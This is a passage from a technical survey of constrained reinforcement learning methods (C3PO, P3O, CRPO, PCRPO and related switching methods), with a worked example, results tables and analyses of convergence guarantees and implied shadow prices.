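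The experiments compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. Besides final reward and cost, they measured cost regret, which adds up the violations over the whole of training. Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO finished within the cost limit with a reward close to that of the best methods, and its regret was clearly lower than that of the other high-reward methods. P3O, a fixed-penalty method, had even lower regret but also lower reward. Part of C-TRPO's improvement came from its longer recovery phase, which also helped CPO. But C-TRPO without the longer recovery phase still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the changed distance also reduces regret.

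### Following the central path with a moving penalty

C-TRPO still needs the matrix calculations of a trust-region method and a separate recovery phase. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, removed both. Their method, C3PO, adds a penalty to PPO that begins before the limit and moves closer to it as training proceeds. Each update solves

$$\max_\pi\; A_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\; A_C(\pi) - \min(s,\, w s)\bigr)$$

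while PPO's clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one. Here $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the predicted changes in reward and cost, $s$ is the current slack, and $w$ is now a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. In the experiments, $w$ was 0.05 and the penalty weight $\kappa$ was 30.

An update may therefore use 5 percent of the remaining slack without penalty. In the example, an agent at $p = 0.1$ has a slack of 0.6, so its cost may rise by 0.03, which takes $p$ to 0.1075. After about 80 updates the slack is down to 0.01, whereas CPO reached the limit in four updates.

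If the policy is over its limit, $s$ is negative and the smaller of $s$ and $ws$ is $s$. The penalty then applies until the update removes the whole violation. The agent continues to learn from reward while it returns to the limit, unlike in CPO's recovery.

Milosevic and colleagues argue that this slow approach can make training safer and also improve the final policy, because a neural network policy that reaches the limit early may get stuck in a poor local optimum there. They tested C3PO on eight tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds each. The table gives the final reward, with the final cost in parentheses.

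| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | CPO | PPO with a learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3043 (15.0) | 3019 (13.2) | 3106 (25.1) | 3210 (28.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 2458 (13.3) | 2841 (12.1) | 2824 (23.1) | 3033 (23.2) |
| Humanoid | 5389 (1.2) | 5746 (12.2) | 5569 (16.2) | 5814 (12.7) |
| Hopper | 1674 (9.9) | 1621 (17.7) | 1696 (25.7) | 240 (38.8) |
| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 1.1 (34.0) | 1.1 (33.5) | 0.3 (39.2) |
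| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3 (23.3) | 20.4 (28.2) | 9.4 (22.5) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.5 (20.2) | 29.8 (23.1) | 30.9 (31.7) |
| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 1.0 (25.3) | 0.7 (28.9) | 0.6 (18.2) |

C3PO and C-TRPO each finished within the cost limit on six of the eight tasks, the learned-multiplier method on four, and CPO on three. But C3PO exceeded the limit by a wide margin on the other two tasks, with more than twice the permitted cost on CarButton. It also left most of the permitted cost unused on Humanoid and RacecarCircle, where it had the lowest reward of the four methods. The argument about local optima fits PointPush and Hopper better than HalfCheetah, where the learned-multiplier method stayed within the limit and got 23 percent more reward than C3PO.

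### A fixed penalty with a corner

C3PO's penalty is a modified version of an older one from P3O, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their criticism of CPO and IPO. P3O solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The penalty is a hinge function, which is zero up to the limit and then rises linearly with slope $\kappa$. It penalizes only the cost above the limit, so the limit is part of the objective. The fixed penalties that failed against CPO penalized every unit of cost.

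A fixed weight can produce the right policy because of the corner at the limit. In the example, the objective rises at a rate of 10 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.25. Beyond that, it changes at a rate of $10 - 4\kappa$. With $\kappa = 3$ the rate is −2, so the best policy is $p = 0.25$, exactly at the limit. With $\kappa = 2$ the rate is +2, so the best policy is $p = 1$, which has a cost of 4.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the hinge gives the same solutions as the original problem if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Write $v(\pi) = J_C(\pi) - d$ for the violation, $[v]_+$ for the larger of $v$ and 0, and $\pi^*$ for the best feasible policy. Then for any policy $\pi$,

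$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,[v(\pi)]_+ \;\le\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda^*[v(\pi)]_+ \;\le\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda^* v(\pi) \;\le\; J_R(\pi^*).$$

1. The first inequality holds because $\kappa$ is at least $\lambda^*$.
2. The second holds because $[v]_+$ is never smaller than $v$.
3. The third holds because $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian, and complementary slackness makes the multiplier term zero there.

So no policy can have a higher penalized reward than the best feasible policy. However, when $\kappa$ equals $\lambda^*$, an unsafe policy can match it. In the example with $\kappa = 2.5$, every $p$ from 0.25 to 1 has a penalized reward of 2.5. The theorem is therefore slightly too strong as stated. Milosevic and colleagues give a version for convex problems that requires $\kappa$ to be strictly greater than the multiplier, which rules out the tie.

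P3O's implied price is zero below the limit and $\kappa$ above it. The designer chooses $\kappa$, which caps the implied price without setting the shadow price itself. If $\kappa$ is 3, training will never give up more than 3 units of reward to remove one unit of excess harm. The limit holds as long as the shadow price is below $\kappa$. If the shadow price is higher, the agent breaks the limit because the reward it gains exceeds the penalty.

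### How high to set the ceiling

The designer doesn't know the shadow price in advance but may be able to bound it. Ding and colleagues' upper bound, described in the first section, requires only a cautious policy and a limit on how large the reward can be. In the example, no policy earns more than 10 and always playing safe leaves a slack of 1, so the shadow price cannot exceed 10 and any $\kappa$ above 10 is enough.

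A very large $\kappa$ makes training rougher. Suppose the agent takes plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.001. Below the limit, each step raises $p$ by 0.01. Above it, a $\kappa$ of 3 lowers $p$ by only 0.002 per step, so the agent is slightly over the limit five sixths of the time. A $\kappa$ of 20 lowers $p$ by 0.07 per step, so the agent is over the limit one eighth of the time, and $p$ swings between about 0.18 and 0.26. Averaged over the steps around the corner, the price is 2.5 in both cases (five sixths of 3, or one eighth of 20), and this average equals the shadow price whatever the ceiling.

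Zhang and colleagues identify another drawback of a large $\kappa$. Like CPO, P3O predicts the effects of a new policy from states that the old policy visited, and $\kappa$ multiplies the error in the predicted cost. Their bound on the total error is proportional to $\kappa$, the number of constraints and the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies. P3O therefore clips its cost estimate the way PPO clips its reward estimate, and uses the more pessimistic of the clipped and unclipped values.

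They offer two ways to set $\kappa$. One raises it step by step within each update, up to a maximum. The other, which they used in their experiments, fixes it at 20 after rescaling the advantage estimates to a standard spread. As with the rescaling by Stooke and colleagues, readers can then no longer read the exchange rate directly from $\kappa$. If the rescaling applies to both reward and cost, a $\kappa$ of 20 in the example allows up to 50 units of reward per unit of cost.

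They compared P3O with three other methods on two tasks, using five seeds.

| Method | Ant in Circle: reward | Cost (limit 50) | Point mass in Gather: reward | Cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

P3O earned the highest reward on both tasks and came close to each limit. It exceeded the limit on Gather by 0.01, well within the uncertainty of 0.10. In this version of Gather, the reward already subtracts 1 for each bomb, so the designers had set a penalty for the harm before any method added its own. In other tests, P3O met separate limits on two kinds of obstacle, and a multi-agent variant kept collisions within their limit.

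The results were stable over a wide range of $\kappa$. In separate tests by Milosevic and colleagues, however, P2BPO, which uses a smoothed hinge with no adjustable weight, finished so far over the limit that they left it out of their summary plot. They suggest the missing weight as a possible cause.

Two related papers set $\kappa$ to 5. In the first, *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the hinge to simulated driving, with a limit on the predicted future cost in each state. On a task with a speed limit, the fixed penalty gave a reward of 685 at a cost of 5.4, while an ordinary learned multiplier gave 566 at a cost of 7.3. In traffic, the two methods reached the destination in 73 and 74 percent of runs, but the fixed penalty had less than half the cost. When $\kappa$ was too small, the cost sometimes failed to settle, and above a certain size the learning curves were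 almost identical. They recommend a grid search and a $\kappa$ above 5, although they used 5 themselves.

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their ceiling is a guess. They set $\kappa$ to 5 on six tasks although they could not estimate the largest multiplier. The first stage of their method therefore trades reward against harm at a rate of at most 5. They added a second stage because the multiplier might be infinite in critically dangerous states, where no finite $\kappa$ is enough. Before the agent acts, the algorithm checks the predicted cost of the proposed action and, if it is too high, adjusts the action in up to 20 small steps that reduce cost without considering reward.

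### The preemptive penalty

A barrier acts before the limit but has no value beyond it, and a hinge works everywhere but gives no warning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, joined the two. (Their abbreviation is also PCPO, but the method is unrelated to the projection method.) Their penalty is IPO's logarithm while the slack is at least $1/\tau^2$ and a straight line with slope $\tau$ from there on, including beyond the limit. The single setting $\tau$ plays the part of both $t$ and $\kappa$. The implied price is

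$$\nu = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\tau \times \text{slack}} & \text{if the slack is at least } 1/\tau^2,\\[2mm] \tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example with $\tau = 20$, the policy stops at $p = 0.245$, as it does under IPO. The price cannot exceed 20, so a noisy cost estimate cannot make it grow without bound. A policy that starts over the limit faces a price of 20 until it is back within the limit.

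The ceiling can still be too low. With $\tau = 2$, the price never reaches 2.5, so the penalized objective is highest at $p = 1$, where the cost is 4. The method's main guarantee doesn't prevent this. Ignoring a bonus term, it ensures only that the penalized objective exceeds the best feasible reward by at most $1/\tau$ per constraint. At $p = 1$ the penalized objective is 2.81, which is within 0.5 of the best feasible reward of 2.5, even though the policy causes four times the permitted harm.

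The bonus term is an extra reward that applies only near the limit and encourages the agent to explore actions that reduce cost. It loosens the guarantee by the largest value the bonus can take.

The paper also states that the method's total violation is always lower than that of Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without bound as training continues. That cannot hold in general, because if the limit in the example is 5, no policy can violate it and both totals are zero.

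The experiments are more convincing. Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots to run under speed limits, with six seeds each, and set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. Their method had the highest reward on all four robots and an average cost within every limit. On HalfCheetah, it had a reward of 3,747 and a cost of 432 against a limit of 450, while a trust-region method with a learned multiplier had a reward of 3,303 and a cost of 515. Their method's costs also varied much less between seeds, by about ±16 on HalfCheetah compared with ±294 for the learned multiplier. Of the four other methods, only one, also a penalty method, stayed within all four limits.

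## Switching between reward steps and constraint steps: CRPO

Barrier and penalty methods combine reward and cost in one objective, whose gradient contains an exchange rate between them. Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests the current policy and then follows either the reward gradient or the gradient of one cost. Since no single update weighs reward against cost, CRPO looks like the best candidate so far for a method that doesn't put a price on what it protects.

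### The algorithm

CRPO adds one setting to ordinary training, a tolerance $\eta$ of zero or more. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates its expected reward and each of its expected costs.
2. It checks whether every estimated cost is at most its limit plus $\eta$.
3. If so, it adds the policy to a list and takes one step that raises reward, ignoring the costs.
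4. If not, it picks any one cost that failed the test and takes one step that reduces it, ignoring the reward and the other costs.

After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the list.

The steps can come from any standard training method, such as PPO or TRPO, so a programmer with working reinforcement learning code only has to add the test. Training can start from a policy that violates the limits. Xu and colleagues stress that CRPO avoids the lag that a stored multiplier causes, because it goes back to raising reward as soon as the policy passes the test.

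The switching rule is much older than CRPO. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) traces it to work by Polyak in 1967. *Analogues of Switching Subgradient Schemes for Relatively Lipschitz-Continuous Convex Programming Problems* (Titov, Stonyakin and colleagues, 2021) calls steps on the objective "productive" and steps on a constraint "non-productive". CRPO was modeled directly on a 2016 method for convex problems with a single constraint. Xu and colleagues extended that method to several constraints and to reinforcement learning, where the problem is not convex in the policy.

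### Seven updates in the example

In the running example, the reward gradient is 10 and the cost gradient is 4. With a step size of 0.01, a reward step raises $p$ by 0.1 and a cost step lowers it by 0.04. Suppose the tolerance is zero and the agent starts at $p = 0.22$.

| Update | $p$ | Cost (limit 1) | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.88 | reward |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.28 | cost |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1.12 | cost |
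| 4 | 0.24 | 0.96 | reward |
| 5 | 0.34 | 1.36 | cost |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.20 | cost |
| 7 | 0.26 | 1.04 | cost |

The seventh update returns $p$ to 0.22, and the cycle of two reward steps and five cost steps repeats. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps is 2.5, which is the shadow price.

The ratio comes out right because the steps have to cancel. Two reward steps raise $p$ by 0.2 in total, and five cost steps lower it by 0.2. After any run with $n_0$ reward steps and $n_1$ cost steps, as long as $p$ stays strictly between 0 and 1,

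$$\frac{n_1}{n_0} = 2.5 - \frac{25\,(p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}})}{n_0}.$$

The change in $p$ can never exceed 1, so the last term goes to zero as the run gets longer. A similar formula holds for a learned multiplier, where the average violation must go to zero because the multiplier is bounded. In CRPO, the policy is bounded, so the ratio of steps must approach the shadow price.

Each CRPO update either ignores cost, which implies a price of zero, or ignores reward, which implies an infinite price. A finite price emerges only over many updates, from how often each kind of step occurs. P3O's price averages out in the same way near the limit.

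The policies on CRPO's list, $p = 0.22$ and $p = 0.24$, are both within the limit and earn 2.2 and 2.4, compared with 2.5 for the best policy. But five of the seven policies in the cycle exceed the limit, by up to 36 percent, and the average cost over the cycle is 1.12. The agent has to run all seven to collect data, so in a real environment it would cause actual harm.

Smaller steps make the violations smaller but not less frequent. With a step size of 0.001, the cost never exceeds 1.04, but five policies in seven are still over the limit. At a price of $\lambda$, the algorithm takes $\lambda$ cost steps for each reward step, so a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the policies fail the test. If the designer multiplied every reward by 10, the price would be 25, and with small enough steps about 96 percent of the policies would be over the limit.

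A designer can reduce that share by using a smaller step size for reward than for cost. *humancompatible.train* (2025), which describes software for training under constraints, allows separate step sizes, though the original version of its switching method used equal ones. In the example, a reward step size of 0.001 and a cost step size of 0.01 give the cycle 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26. One policy in five is then over the limit, but learning from reward is ten times slower. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps is now 1/4, which is not the shadow price, but weighting each step by its step size gives $0.01/(4 \times 0.001) = 2.5$ again.

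The tolerance affects which policies CRPO can return. With $\eta = 0.5$, the agent takes reward steps up to a cost of 1.5. It settles into a cycle with the same ratio, 5/2, but the policies on the list now include $p = 0.34$ and $p = 0.36$, with costs of 1.36 and 1.44. Someone who needs the cost to stay below 1 would have to set a stricter limit.

### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO converges to the best feasible policy. Their Theorem 1 covers problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the policy has one adjustable number for each pair of state and action and gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its number. The updates follow the natural gradient. The step size $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the tolerance is of the order

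$$\eta \sim \frac{\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\,\sqrt{T}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With high probability, the returned policy's reward falls short of the best feasible reward by at most an amount of this order, and its costs exceed their limits by at most an amount of this order. Both statements are averages over the random draw from the list.

The proof tracks the distance $D_t$ from the best feasible policy $\pi^*$ to the current policy $\pi_t$, measured by KL divergence. A reward step satisfies

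$$\alpha\,\bigl(J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi_t)\bigr) \le D_t - D_{t+1} + \alpha e,$$

and a cost step satisfies

$$\alpha\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_t) - J_C(\pi^*)\bigr) \le D_t - D_{t+1} + \alpha e,$$

where $e$ is a small error that comes from the finite step size and from imperfect estimates. In words, if $\pi^*$ earns more than the current policy, a reward step moves the policy closer to $\pi^*$, apart from the error. If $\pi^*$ has a lower cost, a cost step does the same.

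CRPO takes a cost step only when the cost is above $d + \eta$, and the cost of $\pi^*$ is at most $d$. Each cost step therefore shortens the distance by at least $\alpha\eta$, minus the error. The distance cannot fall below zero, so there can't be too many cost steps unless the reward steps keep lengthening it. They can only do that, beyond the error, at policies that earn more than $\pi^*$. If the tolerance is large enough to outweigh the errors, one of two things must be true:

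- At least half of the steps are reward steps. The average reward of the listed policies is then close to that of $\pi^*$.
- The listed policies earn at least as much as $\pi^*$ on average.

The bound on cost needs no such argument, because every policy on the list has passed the test.

In the example, a long run always ends up in the second case, because five steps in seven are cost steps. The listed policies then match or beat the best feasible policy by using the tolerance. With $\eta = 0.5$ they earn 3.4 and 3.6, while the best feasible policy earns 2.5. The same happens in any problem with more cost steps than reward steps.

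A positive tolerance also matters when the limit is zero. A policy of this exponential form gives every action some probability, so in the example its true cost is never exactly zero. Without a tolerance, CRPO would keep taking cost steps and its list would stay empty. A positive tolerance lets reward steps continue, and the theorem then rules out the problem that Wagner and colleagues found in CPO, where early recovery steps permanently reduce the reward the agent can earn.

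The theorem's guarantee requires far too much computation to be practical. For a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.99, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the constants in the proof require nearly 80 billion updates to bring the tolerance down to 1, when the largest possible discounted total cost is 100. Each update also needs an inner loop of roughly $T$ learning steps to estimate the values of actions. But the theorem does show that CRPO approaches the best policy in the whole feasible set, which nobody had proved for a primal method before.

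A second theorem covers policies represented by a two-layer neural network. It adds an error term inversely proportional to the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that term requires a network 256 times as wide.

### Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two standard control problems, each with two added constraints. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps. It incurs a cost of 1 when the cart is in any of five narrow bands of the track, one in the middle, and a separate cost when the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm and earns a reward of 1 whenever the tip is at a target height. It incurs costs for applying torque while either link is swinging in a prohibited direction.

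The baseline was a Lagrangian method with a learned multiplier for each constraint. CRPO and the baseline both used TRPO for policy steps, the same network design and ten seeds. CRPO's tolerance was 0.5. The baseline's multipliers started at zero, and Xu and colleagues chose the best multiplier step size for each task from several candidates.

On both tasks, CRPO's costs followed their limits almost exactly. The Lagrangian method also ended within the limits, but its costs took much longer to fall below them. It also tended to enforce the limits too much or too little along the way, and it earned less reward than CRPO. TRPO without constraints earned the most reward but violated the limits.

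CRPO needed less tuning than the baseline. The baseline was very sensitive to its multiplier step size, which worked best at 0.005 for Cartpole but 0.0005 for Acrobot. CRPO's learning curves on Acrobot were almost the same for tolerances from 0.5 to 10. Each episode lasts 500 steps, so even a tolerance of 10 is small compared with the cost an agent could incur.

The baseline used a plain multiplier update, as in the original CPO experiments, and Xu and colleagues did not compare CRPO with PID control. Their curves show the cost of the output policy, so a reader cannot tell how many of the policies CRPO ran during training exceeded the limit.

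### Why the ratio of steps is a multiplier

The example alone doesn't show that the ratio of steps is always a price. The gradients in the example are 10 and 4 at every $p$, so any long run that stays away from 0 and 1 will have a ratio of 2.5, even if the limit is wrong. In a curved problem, the gradients vary from point to point, and the ratio has to match them at the right point.

A rough argument explains why it should. Suppose the policy has settled into a small region, where the reward gradient is close to $g$ and the cost gradient is close to $b$. Since the policy stays there, the $n_0$ reward steps and $n_1$ cost steps must roughly cancel, so $n_0\, g \approx n_1\, b$. Dividing by $n_0$ gives $g \approx (n_1/n_0)\,b$, which is the last of the KKT conditions, with the ratio of cost steps to reward steps as the multiplier.

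For convex problems, mathematicians have proved this rigorously. Bayandina (2017), in *Adaptive Mirror Descent for Constrained Optimization*, analyzes a switching method in which each step size is $\varepsilon$ divided by the squared length of the current gradient, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy. Write $h_t$ for the step size of step $t$. Her estimate of the multiplier for a constraint is

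$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{\text{steps on that constraint}} h_t}{\sum_{\text{steps on the objective}} h_t}.$$

Each estimated multiplier gives an upper bound on the best feasible value, as in Lagrangian duality. Bayandina proves that the averaged solution's value is within $\varepsilon$ of this bound after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. She assumes Slater's condition, which ensures that the lowest bound equals the best feasible value.

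Weighting by step size is essential in her method. In the example, her rule makes a reward step raise $p$ by $\varepsilon/10$ and a cost step lower it by $\varepsilon/4$, so there are two cost steps for every five reward steps, a ratio of 0.4. The step sizes are $\varepsilon/16$ for cost and $\varepsilon/100$ for reward, so weighting each step by its size makes the ratio 2.5.

Nesterov (2023), in *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes*, proves similar results for three switching methods, using the same kind of estimate. Two of them leave the early part of the run out of the sums, when the current solution is still far from the optimum. He notes that the estimate doesn't require evaluating the dual function, which can be as hard as solving the original problem.

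Nesterov's first method takes constraint steps that resemble PCPO's projection, moving to the nearest point that satisfies a straight-line approximation of the violated constraint. He points out that this point usually still violates the true constraint, because a convex function lies on or above its straight-line approximation. His second method avoids this by using the same rule for the length of both kinds of step.

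Nesterov also gives a problem with no optimal multiplier. The task is to minimize the second coordinate of a point in the disk of radius 1 centered at the origin, with the first coordinate at least 1. Only the point $(1, 0)$ qualifies. Loosening the limit on the first coordinate by 0.01 improves the objective by about 0.14, and loosening it by 0.0001 improves it by about 0.014. The gain per unit of loosening rises from 14 to 141 and keeps rising as the loosening shrinks, so no finite multiplier is large enough. This cannot happen in a finite CMDP with a feasible policy, which always has an optimal multiplier.

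Grimmer and Li (2023), in *Some Primal-Dual Theory for Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Optimization*, describe these multipliers as "implicitly built" by the classic switching method, without extra computation. They prove that this method produces exactly the same sequence of points as a second algorithm that explicitly uses a Lagrangian. The multipliers also give a bound on the best possible value, so a program can stop once its current solution's value is close enough to that bound.

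### The same result for CRPO

The inequalities behind Theorem 1 lead to the same conclusion, although Xu and colleagues do not estimate multipliers from their step counts and the convex proofs don't apply directly to reinforcement learning. The derivation never uses the fact that $\pi^*$ is the best policy, so the inequalities hold for any comparison policy $\pi$.

Take a problem with one cost, and add up the inequalities over the whole run. The distances cancel except for the first and the last. On every cost step, the current policy's cost is above $d$, apart from the estimation error. Dividing by $\alpha n_0$ then gives

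$$J_R(\pi) - \frac{n_1}{n_0}\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr) \;\le\; \bar R + \epsilon_T\,\frac{T}{n_0}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward of the listed policies, and $\epsilon_T$ combines the starting distance with the errors. If the initial policy chooses actions uniformly, then for any $\pi$ the starting distance is at most the logarithm of the number of actions, so $\epsilon_T$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

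The left side is the Lagrangian of $\pi$ with $n_1/n_0$ as the multiplier. Its maximum over all policies is an upper bound on the best feasible reward, and since the inequality holds for every policy, this maximum is at most the right side. The right side is not much above the best feasible reward. The listed policies exceed the cost limit by at most about $\eta$, and each unit of excess cost adds at most $\lambda^*$ to the reward, so $\bar R$ can exceed the best feasible reward by at most about $\lambda^*\eta$.

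The bound from $n_1/n_0$ is therefore within $\lambda^*\eta + \epsilon_T T/n_0$ of the lowest bound, which comes from the optimal multiplier. In the example, any multiplier whose bound is within 0.1 of the lowest lies between 2.47 and 2.6.

This argument fails if reward steps become a vanishing share of the total, because $T/n_0$ then grows without limit. With the tolerance in Theorem 1, they do not. A listed policy can earn at most about $\lambda^*\eta$ more than $\pi^*$, and each cost step takes place at a cost at least $\eta$ above that of $\pi^*$. Putting both facts into the summed inequality for $\pi^*$ gives $n_1 - \lambda^* n_0 \le T/2$, again apart from estimation errors, and therefore

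$$\frac{n_0}{T} \ge \frac{1}{2(1+\lambda^*)}.$$

In the example this guarantees that at least one step in seven is a reward step. The actual share is two in seven.

In the finite setting, the price is also present in the policy itself. Each natural-gradient step adds a multiple of the estimated action values to the policy's parameters, or subtracts one. An action's value here is the total reward, or total cost, that the agent can expect after taking it. By the end of the run, the parameters equal their starting values plus a positive constant times

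$$\bar Q_R(s,a) - \frac{n_1}{n_0}\,\bar Q_C(s,a),$$

where $\bar Q_R$ is the reward value averaged over the reward steps and $\bar Q_C$ is the cost value averaged over the cost steps. The final policy therefore favors actions according to a penalized reward, like a policy that a Lagrangian method trains. CRPO stores no multiplier, but its parameters add up the same information.

With several constraints, each has its own ratio. A constraint that always passes the test has a ratio of zero, as complementary slackness requires. If two constraints overlap, their ratios can depend on which one the algorithm picks. If the example had two identical costs, the ratios would always sum to 2.5, but always reducing the first cost would give 2.5 and 0, while alternating would give 1.25 each.

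The derivation covers finite problems with a constant step size. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, TRPO set a new step size at each update to keep the policy within its trust region. In the example, that would make the two kinds of step about equally long near the limit, so the algorithm would take about one cost step for each reward step. Recovering the shadow price would then require weighting the steps by their step sizes, and the result would be only approximate with optimizers that rescale each parameter separately.

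### Blending conflicting gradients

When a policy is near its limit, CRPO's steps partly undo one another. To reduce this, *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) proposes PCRPO, which replaces the single threshold with a band around the limit. Above the band, the algorithm only reduces cost, and below it, only raises reward. Inside the band, each update combines the two gradients.

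How it combines them depends on the angle between the reward gradient $g$ and the direction that reduces cost, $-b$. If the angle is at most 90 degrees, the update is the average of the two. If it is larger, they conflict, and the algorithm first removes from each the part that works against the other. It then averages what is left. The implied price of the resulting step is

$$\nu = \frac{1 + g^\top b/\lVert b\rVert^2}{1 + g^\top b/\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

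In the variant of the example with a second, harmless parameter, $g = (10, 3)$ and $b = (4, 0)$. The price is 2.56, slightly above the shadow price. The update before scaling is $(-0.17, 2.05)$, which improves the harmless skill and slightly lowers the cost. A plain average of the two directions would be $(3, 1.5)$, which raises the cost.

Gu and colleagues justify the projection by arguing that, when the gradients conflict, the combined step is at least as long as the plain average. That is true when the two gradients have the same length, but not in general. In this case, the combined step is 2.06 long and the plain average is 3.35 long. A better argument for the method is that, for small steps, its blended update never lowers reward or raises cost.

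The drawback of that property is that the blended step is zero once no small change can improve both reward and cost, wherever the policy is in the band. In the one-parameter example the two directions are always opposed, so the policy stops as soon as it enters the band. Suppose the band covers costs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the reward step is again 0.1. An agent that starts at $p = 0.12$ moves to 0.22 and stays there. One that starts at 0.18 moves to 0.28 and stays there, with a cost of 1.12, which is over the limit. The method does not trade reward against harm inside the band, so the balance between them depends on where the policy entered.

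The convergence guarantee requires the angle to be less than 180 degrees. But if the parameters can move in every direction, the KKT conditions make the angle exactly 180 degrees at an optimal policy with one binding constraint, so the guarantee does not cover the policy the method should converge to.

Narrowing the band during training removes most of the ambiguity. Gu and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot. With a fixed band of 20 on either side of the limit, the cost settled at the edge of the band. When the band shrank to zero, the cost settled at the limit itself and the reward stayed high.

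When Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with CRPO, PCRPO earned more reward at a lower constraint cost on two tasks, the walking robot and a humanoid that learns to stand up. Both tasks came from a benchmark they built, which counts falls and overextended joints as well as speed. Training on these tasks ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps, so the results show more about how well the methods bring an unsafe policy back to its limit than about how safely they learn from the start. On a running task with the Hopper robot, PCRPO also earned more reward than PCPO, CUP and PPO with a learned multiplier, and the last two struggled to stay within the limit.

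A follow-up, *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024), keeps these update rules but changes how much data each update uses. It collects more samples when the reward and cost gradients conflict and fewer when they agree, because agreement makes it easier to find a direction that improves both.

### Newer switching methods

Most of the recent work on switching comes from general optimization. In *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025) note that the basic method achieves the best possible convergence rates for several classes of nonsmooth problems, but less was known about smooth ones. They show that optimism, a technique borrowed from the study of two-player games, can speed the method up, and they design "soft" switching rules.

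Two papers from 2026 change how the algorithm applies the test. *A switching proximal gradient method for constrained difference-of-convex optimization problems* always works on a most violated constraint, whereas CRPO may pick any violated one. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* deals with training spread over many computers, each with its own data and constraint. It switches according to a weighted average that emphasizes the larger violations, rather than the single largest violation as in the basic rule, and tightens the tolerance because this average is lower than the true maximum.

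*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also applies CRPO's rule to language models, to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. At each step, the algorithm measures the accuracy of the current model and of a fixed reference model on a small batch of questions. If the current model's accuracy is below the reference model's by more than a set margin, the update raises accuracy. Otherwise, the update shortens the reasoning. A second stage swaps the objective and the constraint, raising accuracy while keeping the reasoning close to the length that the first stage reached.

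The designer of such a system doesn't have to decide how many words of reasoning a percentage point of accuracy is worth. But if training settles near the accuracy threshold, the accuracy steps and the shortening steps have to cancel, as they do in the example. The ratio of the number of accuracy steps to the number of shortening steps, weighted by step size, is then roughly the exchange rate between length and accuracy.

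The small batches make the test noisy. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so when the model is near the threshold, chance can decide which kind of step comes next. The steps still have to cancel in the long run, but the noise can shift the accuracy at which they do.

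## Guarantees compared

CRPO's theorem covers a policy drawn at random from those that passed its cost test, but not the other policies the agent ran during training. CPO's bound covers every policy but is too loose to rule out much. Comparing convergence rates for such different guarantees is of little use until it is clear what each one covers.

### Which violations, and which policies

In the running example, where the limit is 1 and the best feasible reward is 2.5, an ordinary learned multiplier can leave the agent in a four-round cycle in which it takes the risk once and then chooses the safe option three times.

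| Round | Reward | Cost | Cost minus limit | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

On average, this run earns the best feasible reward at exactly the permitted cost. Yet one policy in four incurs four times the permitted cost, and the other three earn no reward. The last column adds up the excess cost from unsafe rounds without subtracting anything for safe ones, and it reaches 750 after 1,000 rounds.

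Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call the two totals soft and hard violation. Over $K$ rounds they are

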